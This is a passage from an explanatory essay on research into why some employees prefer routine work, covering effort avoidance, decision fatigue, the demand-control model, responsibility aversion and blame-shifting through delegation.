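If growth need strength is measured in standard deviations from the average, each extra point of enrichment changes a person's satisfaction by b + d × growth need strength. If b is 0.4 and d is 0.2, enrichment adds 0.6 points for someone one standard deviation above the average and 0.2 for someone one standard deviation below. If d is zero, it adds the same amount for everyone.

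Tiegs and colleagues found no convincing evidence that growth need strength altered the link between richer jobs and overall satisfaction, satisfaction with growth, or internal motivation. They also found no convincing evidence that satisfaction with pay, security, co-workers or supervisors altered it, either alone or combined with growth need strength.

With the values above, the equation implies that enrichment would lower satisfaction only for people whose growth need strength is more than two standard deviations below the average, or about 2 per cent of employees. For it to lower the satisfaction of the bottom quarter, d would have to be about 0.6. The questionnaire is imprecise, which would make any real effect look smaller, but 6,405 people are more than enough to detect one of that size. If a quarter of employees are less happy with more discretion, growth need strength does not distinguish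 them from the rest.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The clearest differences at the bank were in performance and salary, which Tiegs and colleagues did not test. Internal motivation was the only outcome in both studies, and growth need strength on its own made no statistically significant difference to it at the bank. *Employee Performance as a Function of Job Orientation and Job Design* (Sales, Levanoni and Knoop, 1989) found a similar pattern using another measure of what people want from work. What people wanted affected how the design of a job related to the quality of their performance, but not how it related to their satisfaction. What people want from work may therefore help predict who does well in a demanding job, but not who likes it.

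DeVaro (2007), in *Analysing the Job Characteristics Model*, also found that workers with more autonomy were more satisfied, and found little evidence that satisfaction with surroundings alters the effects of job design. Other researchers have found, in much smaller samples, that growth need strength does affect satisfaction, so the question is not fully settled. Still, the evidence is against using the questionnaire to decide which employees should have discretion and which should have routine.

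Some people may still be suited to routine. A person can want challenge and still hate deciding whose claim to refuse, and a measure of growth need strength would not detect that. Surveys also miss people who have already left. If the clerks who most disliked discretion quit the jobs that had it, those who stayed would seem to cope with it fairly well.

### Why might someone say they like routine?

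Suppose a claims clerk tells an interviewer that she likes her job as it is and doesn't want more say in how claims are settled. Her answer could mean several things, and a manager who wanted to know which would learn more from changing the offer than from repeating the question:

| Why she likes the routine job | What would probably change her mind |
|---|---|
| She has a lasting dislike of making decisions | Very little, short of a large pay rise |
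| She works mainly for the money | A job that pays more, whatever the work is like |
| She has never had a job that offered more | A few months in a richer job |
| She expects extra duties for the same pay | A guarantee about pay and workload |

More than one of these may be true of the same person. The experiments with gambles support the first for some people, though a dislike of choosing between gambles may not last or extend to a whole job. Low growth need strength was the obvious candidate for such a trait at work, but in the largest test it made no difference to who enjoyed richer jobs.

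The classic evidence that some people work mainly for money comes from the Affluent Worker studies. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Goldthorpe and David Lockwood and their colleagues interviewed 229 manual workers at three firms in Luton, an English industrial town, including men on the assembly line at the car manufacturer Vauxhall. Many of the assemblers had given up more interesting jobs for better pay. They found the work monotonous, yet most were content with the firm as an employer. Goldthorpe and Lockwood called this an instrumental orientation, meaning that the men treated work as a means to a good life outside it. They argued that the men had chosen the assembly line because they already had this attitude, rather than learning it there.

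If so, job satisfaction is a poor test of whether a job is dull or whether people like routine. The car workers had accepted something close to Taylor's bargain, giving up discretion for higher wages, and thought the exchange fair. Accepting routine for higher wages is different from wanting it for its own sake, and we can infer little from it about what they would have chosen at equal pay. The sociologists had also deliberately selected well-paid married men, who had more reason than most to put wages first.

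Hagger and Star's results partly fit this account. People who worked for rewards or because of outside pressure were no less satisfied with their jobs than others, after controlling for other kinds of motivation, but they reported more burnout. The measure combines working for money with working under pressure, so the results cannot show which was responsible for the burnout.

Adaptation is harder to test. People who have only ever had routine jobs may have stopped wanting anything else, or may never have learned what else they might enjoy. Philosophers call the result an adapted preference. Jon Elster, who wrote an influential book on the subject, illustrated it with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Managers can help produce such preferences. Douglas McGregor, an American management professor, used the name Theory X for the belief that employees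 dislike responsibility and would rather follow than lead. As Grant and colleagues explain, managers who believe this restrict their employees' freedom. If many employees then adapt to having less freedom, they will seem to confirm the managers' belief.

Herzberg's correspondents seem to have adapted to more responsibility. The job choices that Maestas and colleagues studied are harder to interpret, because people may have adapted to their jobs or picked jobs that suited them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure what people want before their jobs change and again some time afterwards. Oldham and colleagues called for such studies in 1976.

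People can adapt to independence as well as to routine. If a clerk's liking for routine is suspect because she has known little else, then so is a professor's liking for independence. The clerk's preference is still hers, and overriding it because of how she may have acquired it would deny her the say that more discretion is meant to give her. A trial period that she can end avoids this problem, because it gives her the experience she lacks and leaves her free to go back.

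Employees could reasonably distrust much of what employers call enrichment. Campion and colleagues list more training, more errors and more stress among the usual costs of enriched work. They also name job enlargement without job enrichment, which adds tasks but not discretion, as a common obstacle to redesigning work. The tellers' new authority came with extra kinds of transaction to process. If a bank made the same changes without raising pay, a teller could refuse the whole package because she objected to the extra work. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy can increase the pay a job requires, and an employer who does not pay the difference in effect leaves some of the cost with the employee.

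The last of the four explanations is the easiest to check, because an employer can put the pay and workload in writing and see who still refuses. Until an employer does this, a refusal is weak evidence that a person prefers routine. Employees who accept more discretion only after a pay rise may still dislike it, just as the car workers accepted monotony.

### Why routine jobs are common

In *Poor Work Design Begets Poor Work Design*, Parker, Andrei and Van den Broeck cite a study that classed 35 per cent of European employees as having low-quality jobs and only 16 per cent as having high-quality enriched ones. The fact that many people hold routine jobs doesn't show that those jobs suit them, because employees rarely design their own jobs. Parker and colleagues therefore studied what happens when people design jobs for others.

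In one study, 211 Australian students, nearly all of whom had worked within the past year, imagined managing an office. They had to divide 32 clerical tasks among four employees, eight each, in any combination they liked. No task depended on another, so the work did not require them to group similar tasks. Yet 67.8 per cent said they had done so, and many gave all the photocopying to one person. Only 2.4 per cent said they had tried to make the jobs interesting or motivating. About half justified their arrangement as the most logical or organised one.

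The students also tended to remove judgement from the ordinary jobs. They often gave a manager tasks such as thinking of ways to improve scheduling, even when another employee did all the other scheduling. About a fifth of the job titles they invented were for supervisors or team leaders, although nobody had asked for a hierarchy. Michael Campion and Michael Stevens got very similar results in 1991 from American students, of whom 56.7 per cent grouped similar tasks and 2.9 per cent tried to make the jobs satisfying.

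The students were designing imaginary jobs, with no budget to meet and no information about what the four employees wanted. They produced dull jobs out of a sense of tidiness, whereas an experienced manager may have good reasons to specialise, such as cheaper training. But real managers may not know much more than the students about what employees want. Parker and colleagues cite interviews with senior executives in which several were baffled by the idea of job design and many assumed that employees prefer simplified work.

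In a second experiment, 218 professionals, mostly specialists in workplace safety, designed the rest of a clerical job in a court that already contained four hours of routine tasks. They could add four more hours of similar work or choose more varied tasks. Those with more discretion over decisions and working methods in their own jobs tended to give the clerk more varied work. Those who placed a high value on security, conformity and tradition tended to make the job more repetitive. Both links were weak, and the experiment cannot show that having discretion caused people to offer it to others. The results do suggest that routine could spread without anyone preferring it, if supervisors who have little discretion design similar jobs for the people below them.

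## Why can deciding be tiring and routine restful?

One attraction of routine work is that it spares people from having to think hard. In the earlier equation, thinking effort was one of the disadvantages of discretion. Economists and psychologists have long assumed that people dislike mental effort, much as they dislike physical effort, but until 2010 there was hardly any direct experimental evidence.

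### Choosing the easier deck

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, devised the demand-selection task to test the assumption. In their first experiment, 43 young people drew 500 cards from two on-screen decks, each time from whichever deck they liked. Every card had a number on it. If the number was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Both questions are easy, but switching between them takes some effort. Nobody told the participants that the colour matched the previous card's nine times out of ten in one deck and changed nine times out of ten in the other.

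Participants drew from the easier deck 68 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of them favoured it. The researchers had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to leave early. Nor were they just avoiding mistakes, because the fourteen people who made mistakes more often on the easier deck still chose it 80 per cent of the time. Another twelve said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, even after the researchers explained it, yet they drew from the easier one 71 per cent of the time.

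*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports the same result in a much larger sample. Its 811 participants did a version of the task and chose the easier option 65 per cent of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so the preference does not seem to come from finding the work too difficult.

*Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out that the harder deck paid nothing extra, so participants had little reason to choose it. But *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* found that people would also give up substantial monetary rewards to avoid a demanding memory task. It cites an earlier study in which participants named a fair payment for sorting tasks like Kool's. On average, they asked for $1.89 when the switching was frequent and $0.89 when it was not. When the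 experimenters in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted two fairly similar tasks to each person's skill, though, participants were on the whole indifferent between them, and some preferred the harder one.

Sorting numbers is very different from deciding a disputed claim. *Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk* (Da Silva Castanheira and Otto, 2026) studied a somewhat closer task, choosing between gambles. Participants recruited at a Canadian university learned that one abstract picture led to close choices and another to easy ones. The gambles in a close choice might be worth $338.20 and $338.65 on average, and those in an easy choice about $301 and $243. Participants then picked freely between the two pictures 100 times. The median participant picked the close-choice picture only 27 per cent of the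 time. Some may have avoided close choices because they were bad at them, but the 22 people who got more than half of them right still picked the close-choice picture only 36 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, participants' pupils widened more during easy choices than during close ones. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, so people may dislike close choices without thinking harder about them, perhaps because they give up on them.

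These results make the experiment by Freundt and colleagues harder to interpret, because two gambles that a person likes equally are a very close choice. Some of the 27 per cent who paid not to choose may have been avoiding a small effort rather than choice itself. An employee who dislikes that effort might happily make obvious decisions and want a rule only for close ones, but those are the cases where employers most often want judgement.

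### Is thinking unpleasant?

People might avoid mental effort without minding it much. To examine how it feels, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks, including simulated flights and real surgery, and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. One item measures how hard the person had to work, and another measures how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

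The average rating for these unpleasant feelings rose by 0.85 points for each extra point of effort. The link was somewhat weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, but about the same for people with and without a university education. The average rating for unpleasant feelings was only 34.6, so most of these tasks were not very unpleasant.

David and colleagues also found that none of the features in Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model made effort feel better. Effort was associated with unpleasant feelings about as strongly in the 117 tasks that let people use their own judgement as in the 241 that did not. A person may still enjoy a task more because she controls it, but control does not seem to make the effort itself less unpleasant. David and colleagues suggest that people play chess for its other rewards, despite the effort.

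Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. Difficult tasks also go wrong more often, which is itself irritating. They add that the tasks may not have included thinking that people chose to begin, the kind in which theories of intrinsic motivation would expect effort to feel good. These are strong objections to the claim that thinking is always unpleasant, but they matter less for most jobs, where somebody else sets the tasks and therefore their difficulty.

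### Decision fatigue

Disliking effort at the time is different from being worn out by it afterwards. In 1998 the American psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited store of strength, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. Decision fatigue is the related idea that making decisions is tiring, so people who have made many of them start to decide badly or fall back on the easiest option. Business writers turned this idea into advice to make big decisions in the morning and wear the same clothes every day.

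In the usual test of ego depletion, some participants do a task that needs self-control while others do an easier one, and then everybody does a second task that needs self-control. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their own pooled analysis of published studies put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which means the average person in the first group would do worse than about 73 per cent of the second. But researchers tend to publish the experiments that work, and when another team corrected for this, the effect was close to zero.

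In 2016, more than 20 laboratories tested for ego depletion using one agreed plan. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, report that the effect "was not distinguishable from zero". Kathleen Vohs and her colleagues organised another test in 36 laboratories, published in 2021, and found an effect about a tenth of the original size. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this test settled nothing. They may be right that some other task would work better, but an effect that largely disappears when researchers fix their methods in advance is a poor basis for advice about work.

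Field studies of decision fatigue have had a similar history. In 2019 Linköping University publicised its researchers' study of 848 appointments in 133 shifts, which found that surgeons scheduled fewer patients for operations later in their shifts. Two of those researchers later took part in a much larger study. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 230,000 judgements by staff on a national medical advice line and found no credible evidence that decision fatigue affected them.

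Andersson and colleagues say that most earlier studies looked for patterns in old records, without a plan registered beforehand or a precise definition of decision fatigue. Such patterns can have causes other than fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which were less accurate when financial analysts had already issued many that day. The analysts may have been tired from deciding, but they may also have been short of time because many companies reported results that day.

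There is good evidence that people avoid hard choices and often dislike making them, and long shifts are certainly tiring. But there is little good evidence that each decision uses up some of a person's ability to make the next. A clerk who says a day of disputed claims leaves her drained may be right about how she feels, even if her fiftieth decision is as good as her first. That feeling is reason enough for her to prefer a checklist, but it doesn't give her employer reason to think her judgement is failing.

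### The pull of repetition

Repetition can also be pleasant. In *Efficiency and Effort* (1961), the sociologist Wilhelm Baldamus described a feeling he called traction, in which the work seems to pull the worker along. It can come from the rhythm of a machine or from wanting to finish a batch, and it makes the work feel like less effort. Baldamus considered traction only a relative satisfaction, because it relieves tedium that the repetition causes.

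Traction fits well with the card experiment, in which the easier deck was also the more repetitive one. A clerk who processes 40 changes of address in a row is much like someone drawing from that deck. If she objects when a supervisor breaks up the batch with other jobs, she may want to keep her rhythm and still want a say in how to handle the batch.

*The power of routinized task behavior for energy at work* (Göritz, Schmitt and Ohly, 2017) reports two studies of whether routine has this kind of benefit in ordinary jobs. In the first, 328 employees rated how routinised five of their tasks were, meaning how far the tasks had become automatic through repetition. Twice a day for a working week, they reported which of these tasks they had been doing and how much energy they had. They had more energy after highly routinised tasks. In the second study, 32 employees answered similar questions three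 times a day for three days. Those who had been working in a more routinised way at one point had more energy at the next, even after allowing for the energy they started with. That makes it less likely that people turned to familiar tasks because they already felt energetic, though the sample was small and the employees rated both their routines and their energy themselves.

Routine may even leave room for new ideas. *Routinization, work characteristics and their relationships with creative and proactive behaviors* (Ohly, Sonnentag and Pluntke, 2006) reports a survey of 278 employees of a German high-tech company. Those with more routinised work generally reported more creative behaviour and initiative, after the researchers accounted for job control, complexity, time pressure and supervisor support. The researchers reason that people who can do part of their work automatically have attention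 to spare. It is also possible that inventive people are good at turning their work into routines, which the survey cannot rule out.

In these studies, routine means a habit the employee has formed rather than a procedure her employer imposes. The studies therefore show a benefit of familiar work, but provide little evidence on whether people feel better when someone else decides.

Elsbach and Hargadon (2006), in *Enhancing Creativity Through “Mindless” Work*, proposed that employers deliberately schedule routine tasks for overworked professionals, whose jobs already had plenty of the variety and responsibility that job enrichment was meant to supply. What they called mindless work, such as photocopying, unpacking supplies or cleaning laboratory equipment, would break up the demanding parts of the day. These tasks need little thought and carry little pressure to perform, so they should leave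 people in a better mood, less afraid of looking foolish and with more attention available.

A required task is easier to protect than free time, and nobody has to look idle. Elsbach and Hargadon cite a study of software engineers whose firm introduced scheduled quiet time. The engineers liked it and got more done, but it broke down within about a month because the firm still rewarded individual output and they began interrupting each other again. The required task must be easy, so Elsbach and Hargadon exclude dull factory work that needs constant attention, where a machinist who daydreams can lose a finger.

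They based their proposal on other research and did not test it. Their suggestion of at least half an hour of easy tasks, several times a week, comes from anecdotes in the business press. They recommend these tasks as relief for people who have too many demanding ones, so the proposal does not apply to a clerk who photocopies all day.

### When choosing a break made things worse

If thinking takes effort, then even a small freedom could be a burden. Inside Science's *Too Much Choice Can Hold Some People Back At Work* (2014) describes an experiment by the psychologist Bradley Wright and his colleagues in Australia. Sixty female students twice put a list of references into alphabetical order under time pressure, once with a break at a set time and once with a break at a time they chose. The students did worse when they chose for themselves, and their heart rhythms and saliva showed more signs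 of stress, although Wright's team had expected the fixed break to be frustrating. The students recognised that they had more autonomy when they chose, and they did not rate the work as any more demanding.

Wright suggests that people doing something new may want "a little bit of hand-holding". Jan Häusser, a German psychologist who studies stress at work, agrees that structure helps beginners but doubts that this explains the result, since students already know how to sort references. More likely, students with a fixed break could forget about it until it came, while those who had to choose had to keep asking themselves whether to stop now, on top of doing the same work.

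Outside the laboratory, people often make poor use of the freedom to choose when to take a break. Researchers at the University of Waterloo found that employees often kept working when they wanted to pause, possibly because they felt pressure to get everything done. Waiting may make a break less restorative. *Give me a better break* (2016), which followed 95 employees for five days, found that breaks restored people more when they came earlier in the shift and when people spent them on something they preferred. Some employees may therefore do best if the employer sets the time of the break and lets them decide what to do with it.

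The experiment was small and involved one minor choice during one short task. It shows that discretion over when to do something can add to stress, but not how often this happens in a job, where people have months to form a habit and can stop deciding afresh each day.

### How discretion protects people

The best-known theory of stress at work points the other way. In 1979 the American researcher Robert Karasek argued that heavy demands do most harm to people who have little say in how to meet them. His demand-control model sorts jobs by how much they demand and by what he called decision latitude, which combines discretion with the chance to use one's skills:

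| | Little decision latitude | Much decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy demands** | High-strain job | Active job |
| **Light demands** | Passive job | Low-strain job |

A call handler with a long queue and a fixed script has a high-strain job. An adjuster with as many cases has an active job, because she can handle the hardest cases when she is fresh and postpone a visit that can wait. In surveys of American and Swedish workers, Karasek found the most signs of mental strain in high-strain jobs. Later research also linked such jobs to physical illness. Inside Science cites a ten-year study of more than 17,000 women, in which those with demanding jobs and little autonomy were 40 per cent more likely to suffer from heart disease. Women in such jobs may already differ in income and health, so the work may not explain all of the difference.

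Karasek's model contains two claims. One is that people with more discretion suffer less strain in general. The other, known as the buffer hypothesis, is that discretion reduces strain more when demands are heavy, and the evidence for this is mixed. Häusser, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Endocrinological and psychological responses to job stressors*, tested it by having 77 people work for more than two hours in a simulated office. Some had a heavy workload and some a light one, and either they or the machine set the pace. Setting their own pace reduced the effect of a heavy workload on cortisol, a stress hormone, but did not change how people said they felt.

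This experiment and Wright's both gave people control over timing, with opposite results. Häusser's participants could slow down when the work became too much, so their discretion reduced the demands on them. Wright's students had the same list and the same time limit no matter when they took their break. Discretion probably protects people when they can use it to reduce the demands of their work, and otherwise adds to those demands. It would be an added demand for a clerk who has authority to settle claims but no time to read them.

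Karasek also worried about passive jobs, arguing that people with little to do and little to decide lose skills and become less active even in their spare time. Boredom is also unpleasant in its own right. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, describe it as what happens when people cannot engage their minds effectively, and suggest that people avoid mental effort less consistently than psychologists have claimed. David and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes chose physical pain over mental effort. But in an experiment that the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published in 2014, 18 of 42 people left alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes gave themselves an electric shock, although all had said earlier that they would pay to avoid one.

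Studies of effort aversion are poorly suited to detecting boredom. Kool's participants drew cards for less than an hour, and even the easier deck gave them something to do, so people who preferred it might still hate such easy work as a career.

### Can people have too much discretion?

In 1987 the psychologist Peter Warr offered a way to reconcile these findings by comparing job features to vitamins. A shortage of any vitamin makes people ill. Beyond a certain amount, extra vitamin C does little good or harm, while large doses of vitamins A and D are poisonous. Warr thought that pay and physical safety were like vitamin C, and control, variety and demands were like A and D. On this view, more discretion helps people who have very little, makes no difference across a broad middle range, and harms those who already have a great deal.

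Researchers usually test for this by adding a squared term to their equation:

Well-being = a + b × discretion − c × discretion²

If c is above zero, each extra point of discretion does less good than the one before, and well-being peaks at b / 2c. Suppose discretion runs from 1 to 7 and b is 1.2. If c is 0.1, well-being peaks at 6, and people with the most discretion would be better off with slightly less. If c is 0.08, the peak is at 7.5, which is off the scale, so the benefit of each extra point shrinks but nobody has enough discretion to be harmed by it. Both relationships are curved, but only the first supports Warr's claim that too much discretion is bad for people.

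Some studies have found such curves, including one in 2014 by Bettina Kubicek, Christian Korunka and Sara Tement on job control and well-being among people who care for the elderly. But few employees have extreme amounts of discretion, so a handful of unhappy ones can make the relationship look curved. Those with the most discretion are often managers or self-employed, and their long hours and heavy responsibilities could make them unhappy regardless. David and colleagues looked for a similar curve for mental effort, which would have meant that very easy tasks were unpleasant as well as very hard ones. A curve fitted their data slightly better than a straight line, but the bend was small enough to be due to chance.

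The benefits of discretion plausibly level off as discretion increases. The evidence that they then decline is much weaker, and none of it shows how much discretion an employer should aim for. Even a known average turning point might not be much use, because people seem to differ in how much discretion suits them.

Stacey Parker, an Australian psychologist (not the Parker who wrote *Beyond Motivation*), found such a difference in another experiment that Inside Science describes. She and her colleagues had 110 students play a human-resources manager answering emails. After a first batch without specific instructions, some students had to answer in chronological order at a steady pace, while others could choose their own order and pace. Students who were especially worried about failing were more satisfied with the rules and less satisfied with the freedom. Among those who also had little drive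 to excel, the rules raised productivity and reduced physical signs of stress. The rules made little difference for students who worried less about failure.

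## Why do people avoid responsibility for outcomes?

The students who preferred rules in Stacey Parker's experiment were especially worried about failing, which is different from finding the work tiring. For example, an insurance adjuster may see within a minute that a policy doesn't cover a family's flooded kitchen, but she has to refuse the claim herself and may lie awake over it. If a checklist settled the matter, she would feel much less guilty, even though it would spare her only a minute's thought.

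### Deciding for a group

In 2018 the neuroscientist Micah Edelson and his colleagues at the University of Zurich published the best-known experiment on responsibility aversion. WKMS's *What Makes A Leader?*, a radio report, describes how it worked:

1. Volunteers filled in questionnaires that predict who becomes a leader. They also reported how far they had risen in the Scouts or in the army, where service is compulsory for Swiss men.
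2. The researchers put them into small groups. Each person then faced a series of gambles with uncertain gains and losses, and chose whether to take the risk.
3. Each time, the person could decide alone or leave the decision to a majority vote.
4. In some rounds the result affected only that person's winnings. In others it affected what everyone in the group received.

People left more decisions to the vote in rounds where other people's money was at stake than in rounds where it was not. Some people like being in charge more than others do, so responsibility aversion is measured by the change between the two kinds of round. Someone who deferred 40 per cent of the time in both would have little taste for deciding but no responsibility aversion, while someone who went from 10 per cent to 40 when others' money was at stake would have strong responsibility aversion.

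When the group's money was at stake, people needed to be more certain of the best option before they would decide alone. Caution with other people's money would not by itself explain why they called a vote, since a cautious person can turn the gamble down without one. *Lead or Follow*, the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, reports that attitudes to risk, fear of losses and a liking for control did not explain why some people were more averse to responsibility than others. Suppose someone decides for herself whenever she is at least 70 per cent sure, but wants to be 80 per cent sure when the group's money is at stake. If she is 75 per cent sure, she will decide in the first case and call a vote in the second, even though her view of the gamble is the same.

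*Lead or follow that's the question*, a ZNZ News article from Zurich's neuroscience centre, reports that almost all participants needed more certainty to decide for others than for themselves. The increase varied, and people with high leadership scores needed almost the same certainty in both cases. Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told NPR that this trait might have made them leaders or might have come from leading. If it came from leading, some employees who now refuse responsibility could get used to it. People with little responsibility aversion did not win more money for their groups, so willingness to decide is not evidence of deciding well.

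A vote also partly protects the person who calls it. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records that her colleagues agreed with a diagnosis. If the diagnosis proves wrong, she can better defend herself against regret and a charge of malpractice.

### Less confidence in the same judgement

Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) report in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* that attitudes to ambiguity (gambles with unknown odds) did not explain the 2018 result either. In their follow-up, which had no gambles, participants looked at two circles of dots, in most versions for less than a second, and said which had more. They then rated their confidence and were paid in a way that rewarded honest ratings. In some rounds a correct answer earned money for the participant alone, and in others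 it earned the same sum for each of the four people in her group. The four had just met and played two team games together.

Participants were equally accurate when deciding for themselves and for the group, but less confident when the group's money was at stake. In one version, 108 people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and regularly saw a summary of their accuracy. This feedback made them more confident overall and corrected their underconfidence when deciding for themselves, but they remained underconfident when deciding for the group. In another version, with no group, quadrupling the participant's own stakes did not reduce confidence, so the amount of money does not seem to explain the drop. Fear of embarrassment might, since the researchers had said they would announce the group's earnings in front of the group.

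Of 316 participants, 241 said they felt more responsible when deciding for the group, 74 felt equally responsible and one felt less responsible. Confidence fell even among those who felt equally responsible. Showing an employee her good record may therefore make her more confident without removing her extra reluctance to decide for other people.

Some participants could also hand the decision to a panel of experts. In simplified form, Bao and colleagues' model of this choice is:

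Delegate if the experts' accuracy + preference for delegating > own confidence

Someone who likes to keep control has a negative preference for delegating. If hers is −5 percentage points and the experts are right 90 per cent of the time, she will delegate whenever her confidence is below 85 per cent. Suppose she is 87 per cent confident when deciding for herself, and responsibility for others lowers this to 83. She will keep the first decision and delegate the second, although her preference has not changed. In the researchers' simulations, the fall in confidence was enough to reproduce the extra delegation they observed.

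People delegated more for the group than for themselves only when the experts were right 90 per cent of the time, not when they were right 70 per cent of the time. On average, participants also kept more decisions than was good for their earnings, which fits the earlier evidence that most people value the right to decide for its own sake. They preferred to keep control whether or not other people's money was at stake.

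### Anticipated regret

People feel disappointment when something turns out badly, whoever caused it, and regret when they think they chose wrongly. Steffel and Williams (2017) argue in *Delegating Decisions* that anticipated regret, the expectation of regret before making a choice, leads people to hand difficult choices to someone else.

Steffel and Williams first tested whether delegating would relieve people of responsibility. They asked 196 people to imagine disliking an ice cream that they had picked themselves, or that a server had picked at their request. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own responsibility at 5.91 on average when they had chosen and 4.52 when the server had. They rated the server's responsibility at 1.69 when they had chosen and 3.27 when the server had. People expected delegating to reduce their responsibility, but they still considered themselves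 more responsible than the server for a flavour the server had picked.

Eight experiments followed. In five of them, Steffel and Williams offered people an easy or a hard version of a choice and let them ask someone else to make it:

| Choice | What made it harder | Delegated the easy version | Delegated the hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free earphones | Two similar pairs instead of two different ones | 11% | 28% |
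| A jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery after an imagined accident | Medical jargon instead of plain language | 20% | 38% |
| An imagined new doctor | A trade-off between two important advantages | 29% | 44% |
| An imagined film rental, with a friend who had seen neither film | Two films the person ranked close together | 30% | 54% |

The jelly-bean difference is the only one small enough to be chance. The film experiment shows that people weren't only looking for expertise, though they delegated more often to a friend who had seen the films. In the doctor experiment, people delegated about as often when they could easily switch doctors later as when they could not. Steffel and Williams take this as evidence that people don't delegate only because a choice isn't worth the trouble. The test is weak because people rated the binding choice only slightly more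 important than the reversible one, at 4.93 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale.

To separate regret from disappointment, Steffel and Williams asked 823 people to imagine choosing between two ice creams. Some saw two flavours they had ranked close together, and others two they had ranked far apart. They said how much they would like another person, Jenny, to choose for them, and then how they might feel if they chose for themselves and disliked the result. Regret items included wanting to kick themselves, and disappointment items included feeling powerless to get a good flavour. People who expected more regret were keener to delegate. Expected disappointment predicted the wish to delegate only through its link with regret.

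This supports a role for regret, but probably a modest one. In the statistical model, the path from difficulty through regret to delegation was several times weaker than the path through difficulty alone. Some of that larger effect could come from the dislike of close choices that da Silva Castanheira and Otto found. People also rated their expected regret after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have been explaining an answer they had already given.

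People who delegated the choice still wanted the ice cream. When Steffel and Williams added the option of having none, only 1 per cent of those offered attractive flavours chose that, while 38 per cent wanted Jenny to choose. In an imagined tea shop with 30 teas, 37 per cent of students bought one when they had to choose themselves, compared with 86 per cent when they could ask an assistant to choose. An employee might similarly accept a job with more discretion if she could pass the hardest cases to somebody else.

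### When someone else bears the result

An employee's decisions often affect a customer or a colleague more than they affect her. Steffel and Williams studied choices made for other people in 2016 with Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves.

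In one experiment, people imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the trip was their boss's than when it was their own, especially if the hotels had two stars instead of five. Another experiment varied whether the boss would know who had made the booking. People delegated more when the boss would know, which suggests they wanted to avoid blame. But even when the boss would never find out, they delegated more than for their own trips. Concern about blame therefore explains only part of the reluctance, and the rest seems to come from feeling responsible when someone else has a bad stay.

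People delegated less if they would remain officially responsible, and avoided delegating to lower-ranking colleagues because they expected to be blamed anyway. They were no more inclined to postpone the choice or toss a coin, neither of which would have passed the responsibility to someone else. Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* describes a further experiment in which people facing unappealing options would delegate even to a co-worker with no relevant expertise, as long as the co-worker could take responsibility.

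Bao and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a poor substitute, probably because the dot task had a right answer, so a bad expert would have cost the group real money. Who picks a hotel matters much less if every hotel on the list is unpleasant. This suggests that people hand over decisions mainly to escape responsibility when they think a better decision is impossible, and are more careful when they think the choice matters.

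### Does the blame move with the decision?

People who delegate may wrongly expect to avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich who played in groups of four for points worth three Swiss francs each. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and the second player and 1 each for the two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the receivers, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

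The table gives the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair division. In the last row, the first player had left the decision to the roll of a die, in a separate version of the game:

| Who or what settled on the unfair division | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
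| A die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating, and most of it fell on the second player, who could not refuse to decide. Leaving the choice to a die also spared first players some blame, compared with the 4.64 points they lost in that version when they made the unfair choice themselves.

First players evidently anticipated this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for dividing fairly and 4.73 for dividing unfairly. When other students played ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

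Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of how much responsibility each player bears for an unfair result:

Responsibility = increase in the chance of the unfair result due to this player / total increase due to all players

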